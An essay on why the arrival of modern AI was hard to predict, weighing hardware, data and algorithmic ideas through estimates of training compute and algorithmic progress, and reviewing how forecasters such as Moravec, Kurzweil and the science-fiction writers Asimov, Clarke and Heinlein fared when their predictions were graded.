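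In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from its five best guesses for about 15 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26 per cent for the next-best entry. The three had trained the network on 1.2 million photographs from a collection called ImageNet, using two graphics chips of the kind sold for video games. The method still depended on people labelling every training picture, and the finished network could only sort photographs.

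The transformer, published by Google researchers in 2017, removed an obstacle in language processing. Earlier networks processed a sentence one word after another, so a computer could not start on the tenth word until it had finished the ninth. A transformer compares each word directly with the others, and during training it can work on every position in the text at once. The first transformers were comparatively small, and the researchers trained them mainly on pairs of translated sentences. OpenAI then built large language models by training transformers on ordinary, unlabelled text and making each model much larger than the last. GPT-3, released in 2020, still lacked the training in following instructions that later turned such models into chatbots.

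### GPT-3 on the fastest computer of 1997

GPT-3 has 175 billion connection strengths, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion pieces of text. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per connection for each piece of text, so the total is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI reports 3.14 × 10²³.

In June 1997, a month after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the fastest computer on the TOP500 list was ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. It performed 1.07 × 10¹² operations a second on the list's standard test. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the same round number, a trillion calculations a second, for the best supercomputers of the time. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reports that training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. ASCI Red would have needed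 2.9 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 9,300 years, to perform that many. This estimate is generous, since it assumes that the machine would have kept up its test speed and never broken down.

If somebody had handed over the finished network in 1997, the world's fastest computer, ASCI Red, could in principle have used it to produce about three pieces of text a second, though it could not have found the 175 billion connection strengths itself. Each new piece of text takes about two operations per connection, or a third of a second at ASCI Red's speed. At two bytes each, the connection strengths would take up 350 billion bytes, and Moravec writes that the largest machines could have a trillion bytes of memory.

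A laboratory in 1997 with unlimited computing power would still have lacked the data and the design for GPT-3. Most of GPT-3's training text came from web pages collected between 2016 and 2019, and the transformer, the architecture it uses, was not introduced until 2017. The calculation shows that slow hardware was enough to rule out GPT-3 in 1997, but it does not show that hardware was the only obstacle.

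### Faster machines, and the right kind of machine

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought AI had made little progress before 1990 largely because its researchers had poor computers. In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest machines available. As funding tightened and the number of research groups grew, the groups took advantage of better technology to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. By Moravec's account, general computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed near one million instructions per second (1 MIPS).

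Chess was an exception because computer companies wanted the publicity and lent chess programmers their best machines. This may help explain why machines mastered chess long before translation or conversation. After 1990, the computing power available to other AI programs doubled every year. Programs that read text and recognised speech began to work, which Moravec took as a sign that old ideas had needed more powerful hardware.

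Moravec also estimated how much hardware would be enough to match the human brain. The retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He compared this with Deep Blue, whose special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He considered it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess with only about one thirtieth efficiency. Nobody had measured that efficiency, so the comparison only weakly supports the estimate.

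Moravec's doctoral adviser, John McCarthy, disagreed with him. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. GPT-3 is evidence against McCarthy's view, because the approach that worked needed far more computing power than he had, though someone may yet find a method that needs less.

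Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and reward, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps for a while and then stops helping. In his view, a general method that can use much more computation eventually overtakes these programs. The two methods he has in mind are search, such as looking ahead through possible moves, and learning.

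Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants programmed in facts about words and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical methods that relied less on such knowledge and more on computation, and the statistical methods won. Sutton thinks researchers keep making the mistake of building in knowledge because the available computing power hardly changes during a typical project. It grows enormously over a slightly longer period, but by then they have already spent their time programming in what they know.

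This fits the surprise of the language specialists who had dismissed the transformer. But Sutton's own examples show that data and ideas mattered more than his lesson suggests. He mentions the huge training sets behind modern speech recognition. The successful vision networks he cites still have convolution built in, a human idea about images. Search and learning were themselves inventions, and each took decades of work to use well. His lesson is good advice about which ideas to pursue, but no one in 1990 could have used it to predict which learning method would succeed, or when.

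Sara Hooker, then at Google, focused on the kind of computing power rather than the amount. She used the term "hardware lottery" to describe when a research idea wins because it suits the available machines and software rather than because it is better. Ordinary processors are good at carrying out varied instructions in sequence, but a neural network mostly repeats the same simple multiplications on huge tables of numbers. An ordinary processor doing this work spends much of its time moving those numbers to and from memory.

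Researchers knew this by the early 1980s, when Hinton and others argued that neural networks would need machines that did many things at once. But according to Hooker, most of the special AI computers of that decade suited programs built from logical rules, which were then in fashion. Chips designed for neural networks were expensive and had too few buyers. The graphics processing unit (GPU) solved the problem. Engineers had developed it to draw pictures, largely for games, but it happened to be good at the kind of multiplication neural networks need. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another group did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

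The GPU is probably the best example of why AI's arrival was hard to foresee. GPUs were developed mainly for video games, and a forecaster in 1990 who correctly believed that neural networks needed cheap parallel hardware would have had little reason to study that market.

Sutton treats the success of methods that use a lot of computation as evidence that they are the best methods, but Hooker's argument implies that they may only be the best for the chips available. She mentions capsule networks, a newer design for vision that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips made for deep learning. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about language, where chips built for transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives that might be better in the long run.

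Saphra and colleagues reply that researchers can also influence hardware, because writing software for new machines before they are widely available helps create a market for them. Hooker admits that her claim is hard to test, since nobody can rerun history with different chips to see which ideas would have succeeded.

### Six breakthroughs and their data

In *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016), Alexander Wissner-Gross argued that data was the limiting factor. For six famous results, he looked at how old the main method and the main data set were at the time.

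| Result | Year | Age of method (years) | Age of data set (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition at human level | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 | Under 1 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Near-human sorting of photographs | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| Human parity on 29 Atari games | 2015 | 23 | 2 |

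At the time of a success, the method was on average about 18 years old and the data set less than three. If this pattern is typical, data seems to have been what was missing. Wissner-Gross suggested that researchers overlooked this because inventing a method brings more attention, money and promotion than compiling a data set.

Six results are a very small sample, and he chose them himself. The lag also depends on which older method he counts as a program's ancestor. He says that most of the winning programs used a "variant" of an old method, so he may have left out ideas from the years in between. Computers became much faster over the same years, so hardware would explain the long waits equally well. And people often build a data set because they think they can soon use it, in which case its date shows when the goal became achievable, not what made it achievable.

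Two of the six are doubtful for other reasons. Deep Blue's data set of 700,000 grandmaster games surely helped, but its speed mattered more. The Atari "data set" was a collection of games, and the program generated its own training data by playing them.

Other evidence that data mattered does not depend on the table. The computer vision researcher Alexei Efros gives the example of finding faces in photographs, which became possible around 2001 with modest computers. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore* reports his view that three different algorithms did it about equally well, and that the real advance was training them on pictures without faces as well as pictures with them. This is stronger evidence than most, because neither computer speed nor the choice of algorithm seems to explain the result. Souza, Geuna and Rodriguez (2024)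 give data a more limited role, arguing that open collections of labelled examples allowed neural networks to fulfil their promise once computing power was no longer the main bottleneck.

Wissner-Gross also suggested in 2016 that people might already have the algorithms and hardware for machines that would, within a few years, write long creative works, pass standardised exams and perhaps pass the Turing test, if trained on the right data. Machines did all of these to some degree within ten years, and text data was essential. But the transformer did not appear until 2017, so he was probably wrong about the algorithms.

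### Measuring the value of ideas

Researchers have also tried to measure how much of the progress came from ideas. The usual unit is the compute-equivalent gain. A new method that reaches the same score with half the compute has a gain of 2, because using it is equivalent to doubling the compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, scored by how well each model predicted the words in standard texts. They fitted a formula in which errors fall as the network and its training text grow, and each passing year lowers errors as if both had grown further. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

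Over nine years, that compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold. The compute that developers used grew about a millionfold in the same period. The combined gain is 22 billion-fold, and growth in compute accounts for slightly under two-thirds of the doublings. A second method estimated each factor's share of the improvement in scores at 60 to 95 per cent for compute and 5 to 40 per cent for better methods. Ho and colleagues put the transformer's gain at about sevenfold, or nearly two years of average progress, though anything from 3 to 46 was consistent with the data.

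The 22,000-fold gain was never observed directly. To check such figures, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, a group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trained small models for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a modern transformer and replaced individual improvements with older versions to measure how much each contributed. Most gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but the improvements together achieved only a 7.9-fold gain because some of their effects overlapped.

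To account for the rest of the 22,000, the researchers compared how different designs improve as they grow. Before the transformer, the standard design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text in sequence. A transformer needed about an eighth of an LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. The benefit of a new way of dividing a compute budget between network size and training text also grew with scale. Developers had followed a 2020 recipe that favoured larger networks, until DeepMind showed in 2022 that they should increase the training text as quickly as the network size.

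Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the gain was 352-fold from the switch to the transformer, 3.7-fold from the new recipe and 2.6-fold from everything else in the calculation. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88 per cent of the doublings in it. On these figures, matching GPT-3 with an LSTM on ASCI Red would have taken about three million years instead of 9,300.

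This result makes it harder to separate the contribution of computing power from that of ideas. The transformer, introduced in 2017, became more valuable as companies bought more chips, even without further inventions. The efficiency of modern transformers has been growing by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but the same series of models shows only a single fixed gain relative to an ordinary transformer.

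It also suggests why informed people missed the transformer's importance. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea whose benefit grows with scale may look modest in a small test, so researchers cannot recognise its value until someone pays for a large one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found the same pattern in other methods: those that depend on large amounts of compute tend to be the most important, but they did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse. An academic with a few GPUs in 2018 could have tested the transformer fairly and still underrated it.

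The figure of 352 is shaky, however. Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study, calls the extrapolation heroic in his Epoch AI review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The transformers in the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTMs less than 10¹⁷, so the conclusions about large models depend on extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have spent years tuning transformers and that more careful tuning might improve the LSTM.

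Ho is just as critical of his own study. It assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, and another researcher has calculated that the true rate of progress could be as little as a ninth of his estimate. Published estimates of how fast the required compute falls range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year. Some estimates agree only by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates, all giving a halving time of six to eight months, measure different things. Two concern the cost of training a model, and the third the cost of using one.

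Many of these studies also count better data as better algorithms. Ho and colleagues could not separate the two, and as Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever remains after subtracting compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models with each combination of a public model design and a public text collection from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the oldest text with the newest gave a gain of 12.0, while replacing the oldest design with the newest gave 3.7. The text collections had changed from pages recommended by Reddit users to scrapes of the whole web, filtered by programs that predict which pages will improve a model.

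This direct experiment favours Wissner-Gross. But Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Much of it kept very large training runs from failing, which a small experiment cannot show. They also think small models may benefit more from careful filtering, because they have less capacity to spare for useless text. In addition, Patel and Han scored their models on fairly easy multiple-choice questions. A filter that predicts which pages are useful is itself an idea, and running it over the whole web takes computing power, so even a clear result in favour of data partly reflects ideas and computing power.

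The three explanations are therefore less opposed than they look. Hooker uses the opening of *Anna Karenina*, that happy families are all alike, to argue that a breakthrough needs several things at once and can fail for lack of any one. What was missing also changed over time. Rosenblatt needed a way to train several layers. LeCun had one in 1989 but needed faster machines and more pictures. By 2012 vision researchers had all three, but language researchers still needed a design that could make full use of the new chips. Even a correct diagnosis in any of those years would have been out of date a decade or two later.

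### Dates calculated from hardware

Computing power is still the easiest of the three to forecast, because its price has fallen fairly steadily for a century. Several people have predicted when human-level AI will arrive by extending this trend until a machine matches their estimate of the brain's computing power.

Moravec did this repeatedly, and in 2004 he described how his estimates had changed:

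| Time of estimate | Operations per second to match a brain | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, with an Apollo-scale effort | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with a weapons-laboratory effort | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

The hardware forecast in the second row was excellent. ASCI Red, a supercomputer at a weapons laboratory, passed a trillion operations a second around the end of 1996. It could not think, though, and by then Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold.

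The last row also looks accurate. A graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money, can do around 10¹⁴ additions or multiplications a second, though the rest of the computer costs extra and these operations are not quite the same as Moravec's instructions. Moravec expected intelligence to arrive later than the hardware, and in *Rise of the Robots* he gives 2050 as the date when machines with this much power would start to rival people.

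Moravec was right about the price of chips, and he was also broadly right about how companies would make and distribute AI models. In 1998 he predicted that big computers "at the factory" would learn from large training sets and that developers would copy the results into huge numbers of smaller machines. But he was less accurate about which abilities would come last. He compared progress to a flood that had already covered arithmetic and was reaching chess. He put social interaction and hand-eye coordination together among the last peaks it would cover, but machines can now hold a conversation and still cannot reliably clear a table.

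The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar argument, with a higher estimate of the brain's computing power, and has said since 1999 that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. Under the terms of a bet he made in 2002, each judge questions each candidate for two hours, so the five-minute test that GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 would not settle the bet.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, wrote on his blog at the end of 2011 that he was leaving his forecast for human-level AI unchanged, with an average date of 2028. He has since said that Kurzweil's argument about exponential growth had impressed him around 2000, and that he expected the world's data to grow with its computing power. This argument is stronger than one based on hardware alone because it also covers data, and because it gives a reason to expect researchers to find learning methods that could use both.

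The earlier forecasters had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy instead estimated the compute needed to train one. Her anchors ranged from the calculation a brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ FLOP, to the calculation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to values in between, based on how the training needs of neural networks grow with size. She combined these with trends in prices, spending and algorithms to get a median date of about 2050 for AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2022 she moved the date to about 2040, partly because she had decided that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about such a change.

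As of October 2026, the dates that Kurzweil and Legg named are still ahead, so neither forecast can be graded, and people will probably argue about whether Legg's has come true. Both already look better than the views of many contemporaries. Moravec complained in 1998 that experienced AI researchers scoffed at a few decades and proposed a few centuries, and Douglas Hofstadter expected hundreds of years. Cotra's lowest anchor, to which she had given little weight, has already proved insufficient. Ho and colleagues put the largest models of early 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times that anchor, and no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed so far. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that models based on compute now centre on the 2030s, but that the field has no resolved forecasts to check them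 against.

The forecast of 2028 or 2029 could turn out to be about right even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. When computing power doubles every year, an error of a factor of 100 in the brain estimate moves the date by less than seven years. Forecasters can therefore be badly wrong about the brain and still name nearly the right year, so an accurate date is weak evidence that the brain was the right thing to measure. Moravec's estimates also differed from one another by a factor of 100, and someone who names enough dates is likely to be close with one of them.

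GPT-3 gives another reason to doubt that matching the brain's computing power was enough. On Moravec's final estimate, a brain performs about 6 × 10²² operations in its first twenty years. OpenAI used about five times as many to train GPT-3, which could not do most of what a twenty-year-old can do, so it evidently learned less efficiently than a brain does.

Moravec was also wrong about who would pay. He asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer "to develop one ersatz-human" when there were millions of inexpensive real ones, and concluded that AI would have to wait for cheap machines. Companies have since spent far more than that to train a single model, because they can copy it and sell it to millions of people. He had described such copying in the same article, but still based his predicted date on the price of a home computer.

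## How well writers and futurists predicted technology when graded

Few people have graded all of a forecaster's predictions when they look decades ahead. Those who have tried have given very different scores, sometimes to the same forecaster.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was to ask how well past thinkers had predicted the future. In 2022 he commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to grade three of them: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, explains that he vaguely remembered people talking about "the Big Three" of science fiction, searched for the phrase and took the names that came up. Their fame rests on entertaining stories, so choosing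 them shouldn't favour accurate forecasters. (It might do so a little, if readers lost interest in writers whose futures came to look ridiculous.)

Arb ignored the three men's fiction and gathered 475 files of their books, essays and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction. It searched these for predictions by eye and with pattern-matching software. Graders gave each prediction two points if it was clearly right, one if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and none if it was clearly wrong. They also recorded its time horizon, how difficult it was, and whether it was about technology alone or about technology's effects on the economy or culture. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of that author's dated predictions.

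Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, Arb's report on the study, concludes that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky used Arb's data but kept only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, and he left the ambiguous ones out of his percentages:

| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 right, 29 wrong (44%) | 11 right, 4 wrong (73%) | 10 right, 11 wrong (48%) |
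| Clarke | 129 right, 148 wrong (47%) | 85 right, 82 wrong (51%) | 14 right, 10 wrong (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 right, 41 wrong (32%) | 14 right, 20 wrong (41%) | 1 right, 16 wrong (6%) |

Asimov's 73 per cent is based on only 15 predictions. Another eight were ambiguous, and if they counted as failures, his score would fall to 48 per cent. Counted the same way, Clarke would get 43 per cent for technology and Heinlein 35 per cent. Clarke's scores are more reliable because they are based on many more predictions.

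Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine". He was impressed by Asimov, thought Clarke solid, and found Heinlein unserious. Heinlein contradicted himself about the common cold, writing in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

### Their predictions about computers and robots

Asimov's best-known predictions come from a 1964 essay in the New York Times about an imaginary visit to the World's Fair of 2014. He wrote that people would use a telephone screen to see their callers, study documents and read passages from books. Arb marked this correct, and Karnofsky thinks the prediction would have been impressive even in 2004.

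In the same essay, Asimov expected robots to exist in 2014 but to be neither common nor very good. He also expected engineers to be working hard on vehicles with "robot-brains" that could drive themselves to a chosen destination. Both predictions were correct. He was impressed that IBM's exhibit at the 1964 fair included a computer translating Russian into English, and he guessed that the company might show a slow, clumsy robot housemaid at a 2014 World's Fair. No World's Fair was held that year, and IBM did not show such a robot.

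At the end of 1983, Isaac Asimov made a bolder prediction in a Toronto Star article about the year 2019. He wrote that robots would enter the home within a generation. Whether he was right depends on whether robot vacuum cleaners count.

Clarke wrongly predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. He did better with communications, suggesting in 1964 that in perhaps fifty years a person could do business from Tahiti or Bali just as well as from London. Arb marked this correct, though Karnofsky takes it to be about business calls, not about whether people would be as productive working remotely.

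Heinlein predicted in 1949 that a radar network run by a multiple electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb's graders marked this correct, apparently because autopilots and an American airborne command post existed. A reader objected that Heinlein had meant a central computer actively controlling the planes. Arb's data collector agreed, changed the mark to "ambiguous" and offered the reader $10, since Arb had promised to pay for corrections. The reader still thought the prediction was a complete miss. Heinlein wrote in 1980 that such a system "ought to be built", which supports the reader's view.

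### The futurists on Wikipedia's list

Later in 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu published a much harsher assessment. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing the names himself, and graded those who had made enough checkable predictions. He scored Ray Kurzweil at 7 per cent, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10 per cent. Kaku's score covers only the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read before giving up. Other futurists on the list were too vague to grade or had mostly made predictions for dates still far in the future.

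Luu then looked for people who had done better. The list had none, so he chose them from memory, which he admits could introduce quite a few biases. A forecaster who was merely lucky would also be remembered as a good one. He has a partial defence for choosing the programmer Steve Yegge, who kept making accurate predictions after Luu first noticed him.

In 2004, Yegge made nine gradable predictions about the software industry, mostly for the next five to ten years, and Luu gave him 4.5 out of 9. Yegge thought readers had been too generous to him. Luu was also impressed by internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, which described how the web browser could become a platform more important than any operating system. The predictions in the memos had no firm dates, so he judged their general picture instead of giving them a percentage.

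He concluded that accurate forecasters understood their subject in depth and studied their own mistakes, while the futurists had a few big ideas and a "cocktail party" knowledge of the details. Dixon, for example, was roughly right that telephone lines would get cheaper, but he wrongly inferred that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. People who used the price of computing to predict when AI would arrive also drew the wrong conclusion from a reasonable trend.

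The comparison isn't quite fair to the futurists, because Yegge was writing about his own trade over a fairly short period, and much of what he described had already begun. Inside knowledge isn't enough to predict well, either. Luu cites Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, who said the iPhone had no chance of winning significant market share. Herbert Simon knew as much about AI as anyone in 1957, and the language researchers who dismissed the transformer were also specialists.

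Insiders may have had more of an advantage once neural networks began to work. Luu recalls that in 2012 quite a few people at Google independently wanted the company to make very large bets on them. Their foresight was useful, but it came more than fifty years after people started predicting thinking machines.

Luu also disputes Karnofsky's reading of the science-fiction writers. He counts a near miss as a miss, and he would not have graded some of the statements that Arb marked right. One was a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Another said that computers' ability to foster human creativity "may well" be put to full use, a claim that no outcome could have proved wrong. He still accepts that the three writers would score well above the futurists he graded.

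Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about what the record implies for AI. Karnofsky argues that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were mostly guessing off the cuff, so forecasts of advanced AI based on thousands of hours of work deserve more trust. Luu replies that this work and the probabilities it produces help only if the forecasters understand what they are modelling. Neither claim can be tested on the old predictions, because the people who made those predictions put in little work and gave no probabilities.

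### Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil, who expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, has been graded by more people than any other futurist. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he began studying rates of technological change because he realised that many technology businesses fail through bad timing. Most of the argument about his record is also about timing.

Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, wrote that 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions had come true and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two out, for a total of 86 per cent. He linked to a list on Wikipedia as support. Luu graded that list and found 4 of 59 predictions correct, or 7 per cent. The list is much shorter than 147 predictions, so the two figures don't cover exactly the same set, but most of the gap must come from how the graders interpreted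 the predictions.

Luu read every word strictly. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Computers the size of books existed, but Luu marked the prediction wrong because Kurzweil had written "and". For the same reason, he rejected a prediction that neural networks and genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection, would be in wide use by 2019. Neural networks were in wide use by then, and that was arguably the most important item on the list to get right.

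Two larger exercises used volunteers to grade predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013) collected judgements on 172 predictions about 2009, using a five-point scale from true to false. Nine volunteers who answered Armstrong's appeal chose "true" or "weakly true" in 42 per cent of their judgements. A second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, graded the same predictions on the same scale and chose those ratings in only 30 per cent of theirs.

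In the 2020 follow-up, 34 graders assessed 105 predictions about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they rated 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false, and could not decide about the rest.

| Who graded | Predictions | What counted as right | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, repeated by Diamandis | 147 | True, or a year or two out | 86% |
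| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 172 about 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 172 about 2009 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Volunteers, 2020 | 105 about 2019 | True or weakly true | 24% |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 from Wikipedia's list | True exactly as written | 7% |

Luu points out that the 2020 percentages are shares of individual judgements, not of predictions. When he averaged the marks for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 came out as "true" and 32 as "false". Averaging makes both verdicts harder to reach, because a few dissenting graders can pull an average away from either end of the scale. But the predictions for 2019 did badly by any of these methods.

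The graders were unanimous on five predictions, all of which they judged false. Nearly all of these were about virtual reality or simulated touch. They rated the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue as the most accurate. They ranked second the prediction that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, while a database somewhere recorded practically everything they did.

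Kurzweil seems to have done better with software than with hardware or biology. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted around 2020 that carbon nanotubes had not replaced silicon chips, as Kurzweil had expected them to, but that speech recognition and translation had recently become usable in ordinary conversation. The commenter doubted that anyone extending the trends of 1999 would have predicted this, since the methods used then were so different.

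Some of the predictions graded as failures also look better now. In 2022 Luu rejected Kurzweil's prediction that computers making their own art and music would emerge in every field of the arts by 2019, and he said machine translation of phone calls was still poor. By 2026 programs produce pictures and songs on request, and a phone can translate a conversation. A forecaster who cared only about what would happen, and not when, might count these as successes, but Kurzweil gave dates, and a business that planned around them could have failed.

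Armstrong suggested grading Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 again in 2029, in case they were ten years too early, and in 2039, in case everything took twice as long as Kurzweil expected. Kurzweil's score will probably rise, because most of the predictions will stay true once they become true, but the same would happen to almost any forecaster who was optimistic about technology.

### Professional forecasts

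The think-tank researchers Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000* in 1967, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. Richard Albright had the list graded for a 2002 paper, and Karnofsky reports that the list was about 45 per cent accurate.

Luke Muehlhauser considers Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident. He takes "very likely" to mean a probability of 90 to 95 per cent, so they should have got at least 90 of their hundred predictions right. Karnofsky agrees but thinks overconfidence is a separate fault, since forecasters can be far too sure of themselves and still have interesting ideas that come true nearly half the time.

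About 80 per cent of the items on computers and communications came true in time, compared with less than half in every other field. These included the spread of computers through business and perhaps two-way pocket telephones. Forecasters probably did better here because the price of electronics kept falling for the rest of the century, so extending that trend helped them predict which devices people would be able to afford. The trend was much less useful for predicting what programmers would get the devices to do, as the early dates for AI show.

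Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar difference in 2018, when they assessed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The forecasts were quite accurate overall, and more accurate for technology that gathers or processes information than for technology with physical effects, such as weapons. The forecasters had an advantage over a novelist writing in 1950, because they were specialists in a field with long development times, and much of the equipment of 2020 may already have been in design when they wrote.

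### Grading with language models

Arb's study took about eight weeks of work, which is one reason so few like it exist. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried to do some of the work with language models. He gave Asimov's Toronto Star article to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and asked them to list its predictions about technology and score them on Arb's scale.

GPT-4o found 6 predictions in one run and 17 in another, even with settings chosen to make its results as repeatable as possible. The newer o1 was more consistent, finding 12 to 17 per run. In a typical run, it found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those the same score as Arb did. Two of the four it missed were about birth rates, which it may not have classified as technology.

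Seven out of ten is promising for a first attempt, but one article is a tiny sample. The models also marked more harshly than Arb, so Spicer adjusted his instructions to bring the scores closer. The models then imitated Arb's graders better, but those graders had marked Heinlein's electronic brain correct. For a cheap check on human graders, it might be more useful to leave the instructions unchanged and examine each disagreement. Spicer did not ask the models to rate how difficult the predictions were, which he expected to be trickier.

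### The missing measure of difficulty

A hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were to get right. Suppose well-informed people would have given each of ten predictions a 90 per cent chance of coming true, and each of another ten a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster with no special insight would average nine hits in the first set and half a hit in the second. Getting eight right in the first set is therefore slightly worse than expected, while getting three right in the second is very good, even though the hit rates are 80 and 30 per cent.

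The economist Bryan Caplan, another of Luu's successful forecasters, has won 23 out of 23 public bets, mostly by betting against people who had made wild claims. This takes good judgement, but it would almost never lead him to predict a large change before most people expected it. Luu notes that the few predictions Kurzweil got right tended to be dull, such as that there would be no global economic collapse. A forecaster who is right only about dull things deserves no credit for making bold predictions that turn out wrong.

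The score also depends on how a grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long journeys, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The 2013 exercise counted these as two predictions. One of its graders marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got credit for one of two predictions about a technology that had not arrived. Predictions can also depend on one another, so someone who predicts faster chips in laptops, telephones and supercomputers may get three points for what is really one guess.

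Arb tried to measure difficulty on a scale from 1 (something people already generally knew) through 3 (speculation that followed an existing trend) to 5 (a "prescient" prediction with no trend to go on). But Clarke's difficult predictions came true more often than his predictions as a whole, and so did Asimov's, though only slightly. If the scale measured how likely a prediction was to fail, the difficult ones should have come true less often. The numbers are small, so this may be chance. It may also be hindsight, because a grader who knows that a prediction came true will find it easier to call it prescient.

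Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark for a good score and that readers have to judge the predictions for themselves. He mentions two papers that found overall accuracy rates of 76 and 37 per cent, but he had read only their abstracts, and he says the rates are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Armstrong claimed that even 30 per cent was much better than chance for Kurzweil's predictions. When a reader asked how to calculate chance, the answer was that the claim was a subjective impression and that there was no decent way to do the calculation.

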